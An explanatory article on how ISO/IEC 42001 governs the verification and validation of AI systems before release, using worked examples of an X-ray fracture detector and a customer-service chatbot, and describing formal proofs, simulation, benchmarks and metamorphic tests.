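# Management-system standards for verifying and validating AI systems before release

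## What a management-system standard for AI is

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work: who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks and test a system before release, what they record, and what they do when something fails. Adoption is voluntary, and outside auditors can certify organisations that meet the requirements.

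The standard leaves each organisation to decide how accurate or safe an AI system must be, and sets requirements for how the organisation makes, records and revisits that decision. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is identical to the international text.

### Organisation and product

Clause 3.4 defines a management system as a "set of interrelated or interacting elements of an organization" used to establish policies, objectives and the processes for achieving them. These elements include the organisation's structure, responsibilities, planning and operations. An AI management system therefore consists of people, rules and routines, and is distinct from an AI system, which is the software those people build or use.

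Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures on X-ray images. A product standard would apply to the software. It might require the software to find 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images, and a laboratory could check whether it did. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the company. An auditor would examine how the company decided to test the software, what error rate it accepted and why, and who approved the release. If the company had chosen a detection rate of 85% and could give its reasons, the standard would not prohibit that rate, though a law or a customer's contract might. Dhiman (2026) makes the same distinction in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, writing that the standard governs an organisation's processes, while context, contract or law must define unacceptable risk.

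The organisation also decides what its management system covers, and clause 4.3 requires it to document that scope. A certificate can therefore cover a small part of a large company. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate that covers four AI services (Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe) and gives no assurance about Amazon's other AI.

### "Shall", "should" and "can"

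According to its foreword, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) follows the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, the drafting rules for all ISO and IEC standards. Under those rules, how binding a provision is depends mostly on which of three verbs it uses.

- "Shall" marks a requirement. An organisation that does not do the thing does not conform.
- "Should" marks a recommendation. An organisation can take another course and still conform.
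- "Can" marks a possibility. A list that opens with "can include" is a list of examples.

The verbs "shall", "should" and "can" all appear in the passages on impact assessment, the process of working out how an AI system may affect people and society. The organisation shall document the result (clause 6.1.4), should consult experts where necessary (B.5.4), and can make the result available to interested parties where appropriate (6.1.4). Only the first is binding. Readers who overlook these verbs will think the standard is much stricter than it is, especially on testing, where most of the detail uses "should" or "can".

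### Clauses 4 to 10

Clauses 1 to 3 give the scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 set out the requirements, which Dhiman links to Plan-Do-Check-Act, a cycle that quality managers used long before AI. An organisation plans what it will do, does it, checks the results, acts on what it finds and then starts again. Every duty in the following outline is a requirement, worded with "shall".

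**Plan.** Under clause 4, the organisation determines whether it builds, supplies or only uses each AI system, identifies who has a stake, and sets the scope. Clause 5 puts top management in charge of an AI policy and of assigning responsibilities. Under clause 6, the organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks against them and chooses measures to address them. It also assesses effects on individuals and societies and sets objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". Clause 7 covers the means to carry this out: money, equipment, competent staff and controlled documents.

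In the **Do** stage, under clause 8, the organisation runs its planned processes and puts the chosen measures into operation. It also repeats its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are coming.

**Check.** Clause 9 calls for monitoring and measurement, internal audits, and a review by top management at planned intervals.

**Act.** Clause 10 deals with nonconformities, which are failures to fulfil a requirement. The organisation corrects the failure, looks for its cause, checks for similar failures elsewhere and changes the management system if necessary.

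If the X-ray company's internal audit finds that engineers released an update without the sign-off required by the company's own procedure, that is a nonconformity even if the update works perfectly. A missed fracture need not be a nonconformity, as long as the company followed its own process and the error rate stays within the limit it set.

ISO builds its management-system standards on a common template, the "harmonized structure", so clause numbers, titles, core definitions and much of the wording match from one standard to the next. Clause 9.2, for example, covers internal audit in ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). A company already certified to ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 has an audit programme, a management review and a document control system that it can extend to AI, and Dhiman observes that security teams may approach ISO/IEC 42001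 this way. The template stays in place while individual standards change. ISO set 16 September 2026 as the publication date for a new edition of ISO 9001, according to NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026*. A month later, Vázquez (2026) reported in *Concluye la gira presencial ISO NEXT* that updated quality and environmental standards were out.

The template contains nothing specific to AI. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 gives three reasons why AI may need more: AI systems sometimes make decisions automatically and in ways that are hard to explain, developers derive the systems' behaviour from data instead of writing rules, and some systems keep learning, and therefore changing, during use. Most of the material that addresses these concerns is in the annexes.

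### How an organisation chooses its controls

A control is a measure, such as a policy, procedure, device or test, that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10, on subjects including AI policy, data quality and dealings with suppliers. (The table has ten control objectives, because group A.6 has two, although Dhiman counts nine.) Each control is a sentence or two long and contains a "shall". Annex B restates the controls with "should" and adds implementation guidance, often a page or more per control. The control on data preparation still has "shall" in Annex B, apparently because of a drafting error. Annexes C and D give background on objectives, sources of risk and the use of the standard in different sectors.

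Clause 6.1.3 ties the annexes to the main text. The organisation shall define a risk treatment process in which it:

- a) selects ways of treating the risks that its assessment has identified;
- b) determines all the controls it needs for that purpose, and compares them with Annex A in case it has missed a necessary one;
- c) considers those Annex A controls that bear on the treatments it has selected;
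- d) works out whether it needs controls that Annex A does not contain;
- e) considers the guidance in Annex B;
- f) produces a statement of applicability;
- g) draws up a risk treatment plan.

Designated managers must then approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. In the statement of applicability, the organisation lists the controls it needs and justifies those it includes and excludes. Under a note to the term's definition (3.26), the statement must also include the identified risks.

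The organisation starts with its own risks and uses Annex A at step b) to check for oversights. Under A.1, it need not use every control in the annex and can design its own. It must justify any exclusion, and clause 6.1.3 lets it do so on the grounds that its risk assessment did not find the control necessary or that no external requirement calls for it. A retailer that only uses a supplier's chatbot could reasonably leave out the controls on designing and developing AI systems.

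Clauses 4 to 10 do not require an organisation to test an AI system before release. That requirement comes from Annex A, mainly from control A.6.2.4 on verification and validation (checking a system against its specified requirements and the needs of its intended use), so it applies only to an organisation that has included that control. Clause 6.1.4, in the main text, does require an impact assessment, so an organisation must carry one out even if it excludes all the Annex A controls on the subject.

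The wording does not rule out a developer of AI systems excluding A.6.2.4, but the X-ray company would probably struggle to defend that choice, because step b) requires it to determine all necessary controls and its auditor will read the justification. The guidance in Annex B leaves a more realistic gap. Under B.1, an organisation can extend or modify that guidance or define its own way of implementing a control, and it does not have to record or justify in the statement of applicability which guidance it has followed. The X-ray company could therefore include A.6.2.4, disregard the advice in Annex B about acceptable error rates, and produce a statement of applicability that does not show the omission.

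The company must still consider the guidance (step e), keep documented information about its risk treatment process, and monitor whether its controls work (clause 8.1). An auditor can ask about all of this, but Annex B does not entitle the auditor to insist on a written reason for each departure from it.

Two companies can thus legitimately hold certificates to the same standard yet test their systems to very different depths. A customer who wants to know what a certificate represents would benefit from asking which controls the company has included and how it carries them out. Clause 6.1.3 partly supports this request, because it requires the organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

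### The AI system life cycle

Group A.6 covers the stages of an AI system's life. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the stages appear in the order of the table, except for retirement, which has no control of its own. Retirement appears only in A.4.6, as "decommissioning", in a list of activities for which an organisation documents its staff and their skills.

| Stage | Control | What an organisation that includes the control shall do |
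|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A.6.2.2 | Specify and document what a new system, or a material enhancement of an old one, has to do |
| Design and development | A.6.2.3 | Document the design and development work on the basis of its objectives and requirements |
| Verification and validation | A.6.2.4 | Define and document its measures for checking the system, with criteria for their use |
| Deployment | A.6.2.5 | Write a deployment plan and make sure that the system meets the appropriate requirements first |
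| Operation and monitoring | A.6.2.6 | Define and document what continued operation needs |
| Retirement | A.4.6 | Document the people and competences for decommissioning |

Two further controls, on technical documentation (A.6.2.7) and event logs (A.6.2.8), apply to several stages. Organisations can define their own stages or use the generic model that the guidance cites from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 22989.

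Testing falls between development and deployment, and ends with a decision on whether to release the system. When an organisation defines its development process, it should already consider how it will test, who must sign off at each stage and what its release criteria are, meaning the conditions a system must meet before release (B.6.1.3). Stages may need to be repeated. If a system cannot operate as intended, its developers should return to the requirements. Monitoring in use can reveal a need for retraining, and the first control in the table applies again after a material enhancement.

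### Origin and uptake

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology (JTC 1), developed the standard. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the text unchanged as a European standard on 13 March 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the national standards bodies of 34 countries then had until September 2026 to give it national status and withdraw any conflicting standards. European standards bodies wrote a separate document, EN 18286, for compliance with the EU AI Act, and CEN's approval did not make the ISO/IEC standard a route to that compliance.

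Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank. This is one reason good figures on uptake have been scarce. ISO's annual survey of certificates first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, which covers accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). There are only estimates for 2026. NovelVista, a training company, estimates that about 350 organisations were certified by the middle of the year, citing unnamed "industry compilations". A company press release from October, LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), gives a figure of fewer than 400. The two estimates agree, but they may well come from the same list.

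Savini (2026), in *Cyber security e AI*, gives a firmer number, though for only one certifier: DNV had issued 46 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026. Savini also describes DNV's certificate for Cognizant, dated 16 December 2024, as the first in the world, but AWS had announced one the month before. The best available estimate for 2026 is a rough one of 350 to 400 certified organisations. By comparison, ISO 9001 had 1,611,729 valid certificates at the end of 2025.

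### Companion standards

ISO/IEC 42001 relies on related documents for detail. Only ISO/IEC 22989 is a normative reference, so its definitions form part of the standard. The others are for organisations that want more help, or for the people who audit them.

- ISO/IEC 22989: concepts and terminology for AI, with the generic life cycle model.
- ISO/IEC 23894: guidance on managing AI risks.
- ISO/IEC 38507: guidance for boards and other governing bodies on the use of AI.
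- ISO/IEC 42005: guidance on AI system impact assessment.
- ISO/IEC 42006: requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which ISO/IEC (2025) added to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1.
- ISO/IEC 5338: processes for the AI system life cycle.
- ISO/IEC 5259 series: data quality for analytics and machine learning.
- ISO/IEC 23053: a framework for AI systems that use machine learning.
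- ISO/IEC 25059: a quality model that organisations can use to define performance criteria.
- ISO/IEC TS 4213: ways of measuring how well a machine-learning system classifies.
- ISO/IEC TR 24027: bias in AI systems and in their data.
- ISO/IEC TR 24029-1: the robustness of neural networks.
- ISO/IEC TR 24368: an overview of ethical and societal concerns.

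## What verification and validation mean in the standard

Control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers verification and validation, but the standard does not define either term. Clause 3 contains 26 definitions and takes the rest of its AI vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, which therefore supplies the meanings of both terms.

### The two definitions

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a glossary for one of the AI subcommittee's working groups, reproduces the wording of ISO/IEC 22989:

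- Verification is "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled".
- Validation also rests on objective evidence. It confirms that an organisation has met the requirements "for a specific intended use or application".

ISO 9000:2015, the vocabulary standard for quality management, has the same wording. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, cites it as the source for its entries on *verification* (2024) and *validation* (2024).

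The definitions of verification and validation differ in which requirements they cover. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a requirement is a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", and a specified requirement is one that has been stated, for example in a document (clause 3.14). Verification therefore covers only stated requirements. Validation starts from the use, so it can also reveal needs that people took for granted and never wrote down. An older ISO/IEC report summarizes verification as confirming that the developers built the system right, and validation as confirming that they built the right system.

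ISO defines intended use by the information that comes with a product or, if there is none, by generally understood patterns of usage. The supplier's documentation therefore largely determines what validation has to cover. If the X-ray company's manual reads "for wrist X-rays of adults", the company needs evidence about adults' wrists but not about children's ankles.

According to Electropedia, objective evidence for verification can come from inspections, alternative calculations and document reviews, so it need not come from running the software. If the X-ray company requires patients' consent for every training image, it can check the hospitals' records to verify that consent was given. For validation, the conditions of use can be real or simulated, so the company could run a trial in a hospital or replay last year's X-rays.

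### Testing, evaluation and "validation data"

Testing means running a system or component under specified conditions, recording the results and assessing some aspect of it. The same test can serve both verification and validation. The X-ray company is doing verification when it runs its software on 1,000 images and compares the detection rate with its written requirement of 85%. The results are also evidence for validation if the images represent the patients of the hospitals that will use the software and the company wants to know whether the software is good enough to use there.

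Evaluation is usually the wider term. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a future standard on AI testing, treats verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals, and testing as one method among many. The definition in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* is wider still and includes risk and impact assessment. But usage varies. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on the verification and validation of AI systems, uses "evaluation" for a narrower set of techniques, such as benchmarking, and lists it alongside simulation and mathematical proof. (The draft went back to the subcommittee in October 2025, and ISO/IEC (2026) registered a final text for formal approval on 6 February.)

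"Validation data" has a different meaning again. Developers of machine-learning systems usually divide their data into three parts: training data for training the model, validation data for comparing versions and adjusting settings, and test data for the final check. Suppose the X-ray company trains 20 versions of its model and keeps the one that does best on 1,000 validation images. That version's score is probably higher than it would be on new images, because it may have done best partly by luck, so the developers need new images for the final check. The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines test data as data for assessing a final model that does not overlap with the training or validation data.

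A line such as "validation accuracy: 96%" in a developer's report therefore usually gives a result from tuning, and a customer should not accept it as evidence that the system suits its intended use. Even a good score on test data is weak evidence of suitability if the test images look nothing like the hospital's own.

### Two cases

Suppose an energy supplier builds a chatbot for customer service. The written requirements are that it replies within three seconds, never reveals another customer's account details, and agrees with the company's help pages on at least 98% of a list of 500 questions. The chatbot meets all of them. But the developers took the 500 questions from the help pages, and real customers write things like "meter flashing red, no heating, got a baby here". The chatbot replies with an accurate paragraph about types of meter, and most of these customers phone anyway. The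 chatbot passes verification but fails validation, because customers needed their problem solved and no written requirement covered that.

The company could add a requirement that the chatbot resolves 70% of a sample of real conversations. Staff could then verify that the chatbot meets this need, which was previously unspecified. The boundary between verification and validation moves as an organisation learns what its users need and adds it to the requirements. Validation is still necessary, because next winter's customers may need something else that nobody has written down.

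Suppose the X-ray software must return a result within five seconds but takes nine. In a trial of routine work at three hospitals, radiologists open each image several minutes after the scan, so they never notice the delay, and they find more fractures than they did without the software. The software has passed validation for that use even though it failed verification.

The company cannot record the five-second requirement as met. If the requirement is one of its conditions for deployment, deploying the software anyway would breach control A.6.2.5, which requires the organisation to ensure that appropriate requirements are met first. The company can make the software faster or change the requirement through its own approval process, but it would be wise to find out why the limit exists before changing it. An emergency department may have asked for it, and a trial of routine work does not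 validate the software for emergencies.

### Control A.6.2.4, phrase by phrase

The control is a single sentence in the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

- "The organization shall": this is a requirement for any organisation that has included the control.
- "define and document": the organisation decides what its measures are and writes them down.
- "verification and validation measures": it needs both kinds. A company that only checks its written requirements has done half the work. The choice of measures is its own.
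- "for the AI system": the measures have to cover the whole system, including the software around the model. NIST gives the example of an organisation that assesses only the security of its model and so misses weaknesses in the infrastructure.
- "and specify criteria for their use": "their" refers to the measures. Read literally, these are rules about when and how staff apply each measure. The X-ray company might decide to run its full test set after every retraining and a shorter one after a change to the screen layout.

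The control therefore does not require a pass mark, even one the organisation sets itself. The "evaluation criteria", which are measures of performance with acceptable values, appear in the guidance.

The control also does not require the measures to be carried out. That step is in B.6.2.4, which uses "should": "The AI system should be evaluated against the documented criteria for evaluation." On a literal reading, a company could satisfy A.6.2.4 with a test plan, even if it never ran a test.

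Other requirements make this hard to defend. Under clause 8.1, the organisation must implement its chosen controls, monitor whether they work, and have enough documented information to be confident that its processes ran as planned. A company whose plan calls for a test before each release, but which has no test results, would struggle to meet this clause or to show under A.6.2.5 that its system met the appropriate requirements before deployment. But the organisation decides which requirements are appropriate, and the guidance on A.6.2.5 lists verification and validation only as something these "can include". Much of the obligation to test therefore comes from the company's own plan, so a company that plans less testing is obliged to do less.

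*Interrelated standards*, a set of University of Edinburgh course slides, describes the control as a requirement on how the process is managed, and adds that standards can be lax or stringent depending on the application. The slides also describe the control as constraining the product, which it does only indirectly, through the criteria an organisation sets for itself.

### What B.6.2.4 suggests

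The guidance first lists measures that verification and validation "can include". It then recommends that the organisation define and document evaluation criteria, with examples introduced by "such as, but not limited to". The table labels these examples "should (example)" because having criteria is a recommendation and each entry illustrates what they might cover.

| Suggestion | Wording | Section with the detail |
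|---|---|---|
| Testing methods and tools | can | Testing methods, tools and test data |
| Test data that represent the intended domain of use | can | Testing methods, tools and test data |
| Requirements for release criteria | can | Reliability targets and release criteria |
| A plan to evaluate the components and the whole system for risks to people and societies | should (example) | Assessing risks to people and society |
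| Objectives for responsible development and use, such as fairness, as a basis for the plan | can | Assessing risks to people and society |
| Reliability and safety requirements, including acceptable error rates, as a basis for the plan | can | Reliability targets and release criteria |
| Operational factors (conditions of use, such as data quality) with acceptable ranges, and stricter limits for uses that need them | can | Reliability targets and release criteria |
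| Ways to judge whether people who make decisions from the outputs, or are subject to those decisions, can interpret them | should (example) | Testing methods, tools and test data |
| How often to evaluate | should | Reassessment at intervals and after changes |
| Factors that can excuse a missed performance target | should (example) | Reliability targets and release criteria |
| Documented ways of dealing with poor performance that results from those factors | should | Reliability targets and release criteria |
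| Evaluation of the system against the documented criteria | should | Reliability targets and release criteria |
| Reconsidering or managing the deficiencies of a system that cannot meet the criteria | should | Reliability targets and release criteria |

The entry about interpretation is easy to overlook because it concerns people rather than the software's accuracy. For example, a fracture detector might give an image a score of 0.7. If radiologists wrongly read this as a 70% chance of a fracture, they can make bad decisions even when the software is accurate.

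### The case against full verification

Anyone who follows this guidance must assume that an AI system can be verified. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft is more cautious: "Some AI systems can be verified". The argument that nobody can fully verify a system that learns from data has three premises.

1. There is no complete specification. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what distinguishes a fracture from a shadow, which is a large part of why developers train a model on examples instead of writing rules. NIST likewise observes that evaluators cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria.
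2. The range of inputs has no practical limit. Even a tiny image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The world also changes. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of self-driving cars, which developers tested among human drivers. As more cars drive themselves, it becomes harder to know in advance what the right result of a test would be.
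3. The system's behaviour comes from data. In ordinary software, an engineer can read the code, see that it treats a whole group of inputs alike, and test one input from the group. A trained neural network rarely allows this kind of reasoning, and a slight change to an input can alter the output.

If this is right, tests cover a negligible share of possible inputs, engineers cannot safely generalise from the tested inputs to the rest, and for many inputs no document specifies the correct answer.

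A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a program impossible to verify. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, but engineers can verify it because addition has an exact definition and the code is short enough to analyse. The missing specification is the deeper problem. Even with a perfect tool for analysing neural networks, the X-ray company would need a definition of a fracture to check its network against. It can use experts' diagnoses, but these exist only for images that experts have seen, and experts sometimes disagree.

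The difficulty with learned behaviour is more practical. A computer can in principle analyse a trained network, because the network is a mathematical function. But according to the ISO/IEC draft, formal verification of deep neural networks is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast in every case and the work can grow enormously with the network's size. In 2025 NIST described formal verification of large models as "not generally achievable".

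### Stated properties and bounded uses

The ISO definition of verification covers only specified requirements. A note in ISO/IEC 22989 warns that verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification". An organisation can therefore verify particular properties without fully defining correct behaviour.

The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of an image classifier that recognises dogs. The developers state a condition on the input (the picture is a slightly darker or lighter version of a reference picture) and a condition on the output (the answer is still "dog"). They translate the network and both conditions into mathematical constraints, and a program searches for an input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. If the program shows that none exists, the classifier will answer "dog" for every picture in that range of brightness, including those that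 nobody tested.

Validation can avoid the problem of the missing specification by covering a limited use. The X-ray company only has to show that its software is good enough for adults' wrists, on the types of scanner it names, with a radiologist checking the result. It can estimate how many fractures the software misses, and how uncertain that estimate is, by testing the software on a representative sample of such images with experts' diagnoses as the reference.

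This answers the argument well enough for a fracture detector, but it makes "verified and validated" a weaker claim. A proof about brightness gives no information about hairline fractures, and companies may verify the properties that are easiest to state instead of those that matter most to patients. An estimate from a sample falls short of proof and holds only for the use that the sample represents. B.10.4 in the Bureau of Indian Standards text accordingly gives the limits of a valid domain of use as an example of what a supplier should tell its customers. A buyer who reads that a system is "verified and validated" still needs to know which properties were verified and for which use the system was validated.

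### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many chatbots, have no bounded use. People use the same model to write code, summarise contracts and ask about chest pain. According to NIST, an organisation can validate a system only if it knows the use case, the context and the specific requirements. A model's developer understands the model but is unlikely to know what resellers and their customers will do with it. The end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight.

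The developer can still verify stated properties of the model and validate it for named uses, such as help with programming. It cannot validate the model for "any use", because the ISO definition requires a specific intended use. Leaving the intended use blank does not help, because generally understood patterns of usage then apply, and for a chatbot those are extremely broad.

Much of the validation therefore falls to the companies that build products on a model. The energy supplier can validate its chatbot for its own customers, which the model's developer could not have done. To do this well, the supplier needs the developer to tell it the model's known limits.

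People still use AI systems in ways that nobody has validated, such as when an employee pastes a hospital letter into a general assistant and asks what to do. Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the impact assessment to determine the potential consequences of foreseeable misuse, and B.6.2.6 recommends considering whether unanticipated uses are appropriate. Both steps are useful, but neither produces evidence that the system works for those uses.

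### Organisations that only use bought-in AI

The wording of A.6.2.4 does not limit it to developers, so an organisation that buys all its AI still has to decide whether to include the control. According to a note to clause 4.1, an organisation's role can affect which controls apply and to what extent. Being a user is a reason to consider excluding the control, but the organisation must justify the exclusion in its statement of applicability.

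It can exclude a control for some AI systems and keep it for others. Suppose an accounting firm uses a transcription tool for internal meetings. ISO/IEC 42001 has no checklist for this, but a defensible justification might include these points:

- The firm bought the tool complete and has not modified it.
- Staff use it only for purposes that the supplier's documentation covers.
- Staff correct each transcript before anyone relies on it, so the firm's risk assessment rates the consequences of errors as minor.
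- The supplier has provided test results for a similar use.
- No law or contract requires the firm to test the tool itself.

The firm would still have duties relating to the tool. Clause 8.1 requires it to ensure that relevant products from outside suppliers are controlled. If it includes A.9.4, it must also ensure that staff use the tool as intended. The guidance in B.9.3 suggests checking whether a third party's product meets the firm's own objectives, such as reliability and fairness, which is close to validation.

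The justification would be much weaker if the firm used a bought-in system to shortlist job applicants, because errors can deny people a job. It would also be weaker if the firm connected a bought-in model to its own client files, because the supplier has not tested the resulting system. Even if a supplier has verified its product thoroughly, the buyer is better placed to find out whether it suits the buyer's own applicants or clients. NIST illustrates validation with an organisation that checks whether the AI system it is procuring meets its business needs. For uses like these, the firm would probably find it easier to include A.6.2.4 with a modest measure, such as a trial on 200 past applications that staff have already assessed, than to defend excluding it.

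## Testing methods, tools and test data

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice of testing methods and tools to each organisation. It does not name or approve any tool. Testing tools come up in three main places in the Bureau of Indian Standards text:

- A.4.4 ("shall"): an organisation that includes this control documents information about the tooling resources it uses for an AI system.
- B.6.1.2 ("should"): the organisation sets requirements and guidelines, as necessary, to build its objectives into each stage of development. One example is a rule that staff use a specific tool or method against unwanted bias.
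- B.6.2.4 ("can"): its verification and validation measures can include testing methods and tools.

The examples of "tooling resources" in B.4.4 include algorithms, data-cleaning tools, evaluation methods and hardware. The X-ray company's inventory would therefore cover the script that calculates its detection rate as well as the software that trains its model.

An organisation writes its own rule against bias. If the X-ray company has fairness as an objective, it could require staff to use a particular script to compare detection rates for men and women before each release. A release without that comparison would then be a nonconformity, even though ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention the script.

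This freedom keeps the standard from going out of date as tools change, but the standard contains little guidance on how to test an AI system. ISO and IEC are supplying that guidance in a separate series.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

Four parts of the series matter most here, and only one of them has reached publication.

- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives an overview of testing and applies ISO's existing software-testing standards to AI. It came out in November 2025.
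- Part 3, the draft discussed in the previous section, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. In August 2026 the latest version from ISO/IEC was still the second final draft.
- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will cover red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The project began in April 2025, and in August 2026 ISO/IEC still had it as an approved work item, an early stage.
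- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover generative systems that take a text prompt and return text. A working group has prepared a draft, which builds partly on the unfinished Part 7.

The introduction to Part 2 describes the other three in the present tense, so a reader could easily assume they are available. An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using any of them.

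Organisations that choose to follow Part 2 must test AI systems in accordance with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, which covers test processes, and document the tests in accordance with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3. These are general software standards, so a company that already uses them can keep its procedures and add what is needed for AI.

The main idea that Part 2 takes from those standards is risk-based testing, in which the risks determine the tests. The energy supplier from the previous section could apply it to its chatbot as follows:

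1. Staff identify what could go wrong in each part of the system, including the data, the model, the inputs and the outputs. One risk is that the chatbot gives bad advice to a customer who smells gas. Another is that it greets people clumsily.
2. They estimate how severe and how likely each event is. On scales of 1 to 5, they might give the gas advice 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, and the greeting 1 and 4.
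3. They combine the two, for example by multiplying them, and rank the results. The gas advice scores 10 and the greeting 4.
4. They choose a treatment for each risk. The gas advice gets its own set of test conversations, and the greeting gets a quick review.

Testing cannot treat every risk. ISO/IEC gives the example of a shortage of trained designers, which needs a different remedy. Treating one risk can also create another. For example, if the supplier makes the chatbot pass every mention of gas to a human, people with ordinary questions about their gas bills may block the emergency line.

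Part 2 also adds two levels of testing to the usual sequence for software, first for the quality of the data and then for the model on its own. They come after tests of small units of code and before tests of whether the components work together, whether the whole system works, and whether users accept it. Testing each level separately makes faults easier to trace. If the X-ray model does well alone but the finished product misses fractures, the fault may be in the code that shrinks the images before the model receives them.

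### Formal proof of a bounded property

The brightness check on the dog classifier in the previous section was a formal proof. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 describes four steps: write the desired property in mathematical form, build a simplified model of the system, check that model with a verification tool, and keep monitoring the real system.

A very small example shows how the check works. Suppose a network has one input, x, which is the amount by which someone brightens or darkens a reference X-ray of a fracture. The limits are −0.1 and 0.1. The network has two artificial neurons:

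- h₁ = ReLU(1 + 2x)
- h₂ = ReLU(0.5 − x)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output is y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.8, and the software reports a fracture when y is above 0.5. The company wants to prove that the software reports a fracture for every x within the limits.

A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an x within the limits for which the network's equations give a y of 0.5 or less. Both neurons stay positive in this range, so ReLU changes nothing and the equations simplify to y = 0.7 + x. For y to be 0.5 or less, x would have to be −0.2 or less, which is outside the limits. There is no counterexample, so the company has proved that y is above 0.5 for every x within the limits.

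Abstract interpretation is a quicker but rougher method. Its simplest form calculates a range for each neuron separately. Here h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, which puts y between 0.4 and 1.0. Some of that range is below 0.5, so the method cannot confirm the property, even though the property is true. The lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x = −0.1, with the lowest h₂, which occurs at x = 0.1.

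The draft describes abstract interpretation as sound but potentially incomplete, meaning that any property it reports as holding does hold, but it may fail to confirm some true properties. Engineers accept this because the method works on larger networks than exact solvers can handle. An exact solver must account for each ReLU neuron being either on or off. Two neurons give four combinations and 50 give more than a quadrillion, although solvers can rule out many at a time.

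Organisations can also prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. Model checking, another method in the draft, explores the states a system can reach. The energy supplier could use it to check that once the chatbot has flagged a gas leak, no sequence of menu choices can return the customer to billing questions without first offering a transfer to a person. If such a sequence exists, the tool normally produces it, so the engineers have a specific fault to fix.

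The X-ray company's proof covers only the property the company stated, not whether the reference X-ray really shows a fracture. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof could fail in the running software.

### Simulation

Once developers have a prototype, they can use simulation to test it in conditions that are too dangerous, rare or expensive to test in reality. The draft recommends simulation particularly for AI that controls physical equipment, such as cars and surgical robots.

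In a hypothetical example, developers are testing a robot that carries medicines along hospital corridors. They list the conditions that matter, such as lighting, wet floors and how fast people walk, and set a range for each. They build a simulated corridor and run 20,000 trips, including many in which a child runs out of a doorway one metre ahead. The robot hits someone on 12 trips, 11 of them on wet floors, so the developers change how it brakes and run the same trips again.

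The developers used the simulation to find a weakness without hurting anyone, and they can repeat the conditions exactly. But 12 collisions in 20,000 trips is not an estimate of the collision rate in a real hospital, because they deliberately included far more running children than a hospital would have.

The results also depend on how accurate the simulator is. Suppose the simulated robot stops within 0.8 metres on a wet floor, but the real one needs 1.3 metres. The simulator would show it stopping safely in front of a child whom the real robot would hit. Measuring the real robot's stopping distance on a wet floor would reveal this error, but running another million simulated trips would not.

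### Statistical benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The draft groups benchmarking with techniques such as calibration analysis, which checks whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The energy supplier could collect 400 real messages from last winter. Before the test, two members of staff write down what a correct reply to each message must contain. The chatbot then answers all 400, and the staff find 340 correct replies (85%). When they split the results by subject, they find a weakness that the overall score hid and that matters most in winter. The chatbot answered 285 of 300 billing questions correctly (95%), but only 55 of 100 questions about heating failures (55%).

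A benchmark is good for comparing versions of a system and estimating how often it succeeds on tasks like those in the benchmark. It gives little information about tasks that are rare or missing from the benchmark. The choice of metrics and the number of examples also limit what a score can show, as the section on reliability targets explains.

### Metamorphic tests

Benchmarks need correct answers, which are expensive if a radiologist has to supply each one. Metamorphic testing avoids this cost by checking whether related inputs give outputs that are related in the expected way. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 (2021) includes it among its test design techniques.

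The X-ray company could take 1,000 wrist images that nobody has diagnosed and make a mirror image of each. A mirrored right wrist looks like a left wrist, and mirroring cannot add or remove a fracture, so the software should give the same answer for both images in a pair. If it gives different answers for 40 pairs, it must be wrong about one image in each, so the company has found 40 errors without needing a diagnosis for any image.

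Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a program that reports "no fracture" for every image would pass this test. The relation between the inputs must also be valid. Mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the other side of the body, as it does in a rare medical condition, so software that responds differently to the mirrored image may be working correctly.

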